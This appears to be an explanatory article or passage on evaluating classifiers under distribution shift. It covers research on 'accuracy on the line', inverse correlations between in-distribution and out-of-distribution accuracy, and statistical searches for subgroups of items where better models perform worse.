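If a system has an adjustable setting, the evaluator can run it at several values, plot the average scores for the two qualities, and join the points with a line. Where the line slopes downwards, changing the setting improves one quality and worsens the other. If another system lies above the line, it achieves a better combination of the two qualities than any tested setting.

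## Finding groups of items that run against the average

Even if better systems score higher on average, they can do worse on some group of items. Researchers have looked for such groups mainly with classifiers, models that sort images or texts into categories. The two qualities are a classifier's accuracy on unseen examples from the same sources as its training data (its *familiar accuracy*) and its accuracy on examples from elsewhere (its *new-setting accuracy*). Researchers call the two kinds of data "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution". For example, a hospital that buys a model for reading chest X-rays may know the model's accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training data, but it needs to know how accurate the model will be on its own patients.

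The two accuracies can conflict if a model relies on a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, gives the example of an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays that happens to correlate with a disease. A model that relies on the marking will do better at that hospital, but may miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the marking.

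### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on data from a new setting against its accuracy on familiar data. For most pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a rising line. Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy on familiar data explained 99.7% of the variance in accuracy on a later collection of similar photographs. For 162 models trained on satellite images and tested on images from later years, the figure was 98.4%.

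The line is straight only after a *probit transform*, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, an improvement from 89% to 99% is about four times as large as one from 50% to 60%.

Miller and colleagues themselves found exceptions to this pattern. On slides of breast cancer tissue, models that scored 95% on familiar data scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on data from a hospital they had not seen. Even so, many researchers took the pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice, according to *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

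### When the line slopes downwards

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found a negative correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy at the new hospital, using the same tissue slides. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting points, retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data, and measured both accuracies. For nearly every network, the classifiers that were more accurate on familiar data tended to do worse at the new hospital. The pattern was clearer when they also trained classifiers to rely on different features from one another, which gave a wider range of accuracies.

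The inverse relation disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the longest-trained classifiers. New-setting accuracy differed a lot between networks, while familiar accuracy hardly varied, so the points formed a vertical line. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse relations by comparing too narrow a range of models. Some studies kept only the models with the highest familiar accuracy, which excludes any model with lower familiar accuracy but higher new-setting accuracy. Teney and colleagues also tested five other datasets and found inverse relations, to varying degrees, in four of them.

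These results don't show that models must give up one accuracy for the other. As Teney and colleagues point out, the best published methods for the tissue slides beat all of their classifiers on both.

Wrong labels in the training data are one possible cause. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced an inverse relation using satellite images in which the region of the world was a shortcut to the right label. They added random errors to about half of the training labels and trained more than 400 models in various ways. Among models that had learned every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy in the new setting. The relation was positive when the labels were clean, so the shortcut alone was not enough to reverse it. It was weaker but still positive when training stopped before models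 had learned all the wrong labels. Nobody has shown that label errors caused the inverse relations in Teney and colleagues' data.

In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) looked for individual images on which accuracy falls as models improve overall. One example is a photograph labelled "Dalmatian" that also shows a football. Only the better models detect the ball, which draws them away from the "correct" answer. To avoid such ambiguous or wrong labels, they kept only images that a strong pretrained model classified correctly. From these they picked the 100 in each of ten categories on which accuracy fell most. As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on the 1,000 chosen images fell by about 20 points. They chose the images using one network design and saw the same fall with another. With models pretrained on larger datasets, accuracy on the chosen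 images rose with accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Results on single items can change from one training run to the next, so this kind of study needs many runs. Kaplun and colleagues used 50 runs for each design on CIFAR-10. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) reports that larger language models do worse than smaller ones on some items, based on ten pretraining runs with five rounds of further training for each.

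### Searching for the largest group

Salaudeen and colleagues searched for much larger groups. They trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an X-ray was abnormal, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection.

They recorded the results in a matrix with one row per model and one column per X-ray, entering 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model's accuracy on any group of X-rays is the share of ones in its row across that group's columns. For a fixed group size, the aim is to find the group with the lowest correlation, across models, between familiar accuracy and group accuracy.

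There are too many possible sets of X-rays to try them all, so Salaudeen and colleagues gave every X-ray a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusted all the weights together, in small steps that lowered the correlation. A penalty kept the total weight close to the chosen group size. They used 60% of the models for the search, another 20% to choose its settings, and the last 20% to calculate the final correlation. They repeated the search for other group sizes.

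For wildlife photographs taken by automatic cameras at a new location, the correlation was 0.89 across all 6,122 images but −0.77 within a group of 1,000. In the paper's examples, the bobcats in this group are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while those in the images left out appear in daylight in the middle of the picture. For the chest X-rays, the correlation fell from 0.86 across the full set to −0.60 within a group of 55,000, or 77% of the total. The paper's detailed results give −0.46 for a group of that size.

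The table uses those detailed results. It shows the largest group in each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| New setting | Examples | Size of group | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, group | Rank correlation, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | +0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | +0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | +0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
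| Everyday objects | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | +0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | +0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | +0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | +0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The last column gives the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, so a few models with extreme accuracies can't dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues say that this check leaves their conclusions unchanged. That holds for the X-rays and the online comments, but the rank correlation is positive for hospital 5 and the sketches, so a minority of unusual models probably produced the negative figures there. The rank correlation for the group of 1,000 wildlife photographs is negative but weaker, at only −0.22.

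MIT EECS quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. Those percentages seem to be the smallest and largest group sizes. The correlations are too weak to support the claim in general. With a correlation of −0.3, a model two standard deviations above average on familiar data should be about 0.6 standard deviations below average on the group, which is far from the worst.

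### Would a search always find something?

With this many examples to choose from, a search can find a negative group by luck. Suppose 1,000 models classify 2,000 images, and their results on each image are independent of familiar accuracy and of the results on other images. By chance, about half of the images will have a slightly negative correlation with familiar accuracy. The average score on those 1,000 images would have a correlation of about −0.6, because averaging removes most of the noise that hides each tiny correlation.

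On a fresh set of models, the correlation for this group would be close to zero. That makes the separate test models the most important control in the study. Some of them could still resemble the search models too closely, since two sizes of the same network design may make the same mistakes. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the X-ray search with each family of designs placed entirely among the search models or entirely among the test models. The relation was weaker, but their conclusions did not change.

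They also compared the groups with random groups of 1,000 wildlife photographs, which had a correlation of 0.89, the same as the full set. This shows that small size alone doesn't make a group's correlation negative, but the test is easy to pass because the random groups were not selected by a search.

Another comparison used the examples that models most often got wrong. If the search had merely collected very hard or mislabelled images, these hardest examples should show the same inverse relation. Salaudeen and colleagues report that their correlation is near zero. This is often true in the smallest groups, probably because every model gets every example wrong, so accuracy doesn't vary. But the correlation was −0.44 for the 7,500 hardest X-rays and −0.48 for the 2,500 hardest slides from hospital 5. Difficulty may therefore explain part of the effect in groups of that size. It doesn't explain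 the effect in the large X-ray groups, since the correlation was +0.80 for the 50,000 hardest X-rays and −0.83 for the 50,000 that the search selected.

Using separate models does not protect against wrong labels in the test data, because better models are more likely to disagree with a wrong label. A mislabelled image will therefore tend to run against the average whichever models an evaluator uses. Kaplun and colleagues' filter is a partial remedy. Evaluators could also check the labels on a sample from the group.

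The search doesn't always find a large group, as the sketches show. But a failed search doesn't prove that no such group exists, because the method can miss the best one. For 50 wildlife photographs, it returned a group with a correlation of +0.40, although it had found groups with correlations of −0.90 for 20 photographs and −0.91 for 250.

Whether a group runs against the average also depends on which models the evaluator tests. Salaudeen and colleagues tested general models that handle both images and text, without training them on the familiar data. On the groups the search had selected, these models had positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00. They caution that this doesn't mean the models are robust, because both datasets may have been new to the models or both may have been in their training data.

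### Why the reversal cannot reach every item

In this invented example, three models classify ten wildlife photographs from a new location, seven taken in daylight and three in infrared.

| Model | Familiar accuracy | Daylight photos right | Infrared photos right | All photos right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 2 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 10 |
| B | 80% | 4 of 7 | 2 of 3 | 6 of 10 |
| C | 90% | 6 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 7 of 10 |

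Accuracy on all ten photographs has a correlation of +1 with familiar accuracy, but accuracy on the infrared ones has a correlation of −1. With each step up in familiar accuracy, a model gets two more daylight photographs right and one fewer infrared photograph, so its total rises by one.

This is true in general because familiar accuracy is a single number for each model, while new-setting accuracy is an average over items:

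*covariance of familiar and new-setting accuracy = average, over the new items, of each item's covariance with familiar accuracy*

If the left-hand side is positive, at least one item's covariance must be positive. A positive average can therefore hide a group of items with negative covariances, but the covariances cannot all be negative.

Translation has no such limit, because adequacy and fluency both vary from sentence to sentence. The covariance between systems' average adequacy and average fluency therefore also includes pairs that match adequacy on one sentence with fluency on another. Because of these pairs, the two averages could rise together in the earlier model with ability and difficulty terms, even though every sentence had a trade-off.

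The formula also limits how much a better model can gain on the X-rays. If the better model gets no more of the 55,000 selected X-rays right than a weaker model does, its whole advantage must come from the other 16,433. Those are 23% of the set, so its accuracy in the new setting can be at most 23 percentage points higher.

The formula also suggests a simpler search. An evaluator can calculate each item's covariance with familiar accuracy and take the items with the lowest values. No other group of that size has a lower covariance. Salaudeen and colleagues needed a more elaborate method because they minimised the correlation, which also depends on how much group accuracy varies between models. They also applied the probit transform before calculating the correlation, and the formula is exact only for plain accuracies because the transform of an average is not the average of the transformed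 values.

A single item with a negative covariance is enough to form a negative group, so the existence of such a group is weak evidence of a shortcut. Its size matters more. Salaudeen and colleagues write in their conference abstract that accuracy on the line "can be" an artefact of combining different kinds of examples. In another version of the paper, they write that it "often" is, but their results support "can be" better.

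### Testing a group on new items

Salaudeen and colleagues tested their groups on new models but not on new images. A hospital needs both tests, because its future patients are not among the 71,433 X-rays. The search produces only a list of images, so to test a group on new images, the evaluator first has to turn the list into a rule for which images belong, such as "taken in infrared".

To check whether a group found by searching shares a recognisable feature, the evaluator should set aside half of the images before the search, keeping images of the same patient or from the same camera sequence in the same half. After searching the first half, the evaluator looks for features that are more common in the group than outside it and writes a rule based on them. The evaluator then applies the rule to the second half and calculates the correlation there, using models that played no part in the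 search. The correlation will probably be weaker than in the original group, because the rule will include some images that the search would have left out. If it is still clearly negative, better models do worse on a recognisable kind of image. If it is zero or positive, the rule has failed, although the original group may still have something else in common.

Finding a rule that describes the selected X-rays is the hard part. Salaudeen and colleagues had medical records for the X-rays and found that 68% of the selected group had one category of pleural condition (affecting the lining around the lungs), compared with 61% overall. They conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with such conditions. But a condition that is slightly more common in the group may have nothing to do with the reversal. Calculating the correlation for all X-rays with the condition,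 and only those, would be a more direct test. The records do rule out one simple explanation, that the search selected an unusually high share of healthy or abnormal X-rays. In the group, 39% had no abnormal finding, compared with 38% overall.

For photographs without such records, Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models write captions and propose differences between the selected images and the familiar ones. For the wildlife photographs, the models suggested frost, motion blur and glare, among other differences, which are plausible and easy to check. For a set of ordinary photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people, one suggestion was "x-ray or radiographic", which is implausible. The researchers call the method inconsistent.

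The researchers also found that groups of different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict, even though they searched for each group separately. They treat this as evidence that the groups are coherent. The overlap shows that the search keeps returning to the same images, but this would happen whenever those images had the lowest covariances, whether or not they shared a visible feature.

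If no rule in words identifies the group, the evaluator can train a separate classifier to recognise its members and apply that classifier to the second half. This can confirm that the group extends to new images, but it doesn't explain why.

An evaluator who already suspects a particular shortcut can define the groups in advance instead of searching for them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) does this for text classifiers, using an actor's name as the shortcut. In its three test conditions, the name is absent, points to the right label or points to the wrong one. Standard training averages 73% accuracy across the three conditions, weighted equally, and a method designed to resist shortcuts averages 70%. When the name points to the wrong label, however, standard training gets only 57% right, compared with 67% for the other method.

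A second new setting can test whether a rule describes a lasting weakness. Better models tend to do well everywhere, so their accuracies in two new settings will usually correlate even if the settings have no shortcut in common. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore removes the effect of accuracy in the familiar setting from both new accuracies before correlating them. An evaluator could do the same with infrared photographs from two locations. If the same models do worse than expected at both, they probably have a general weakness with infrared images.
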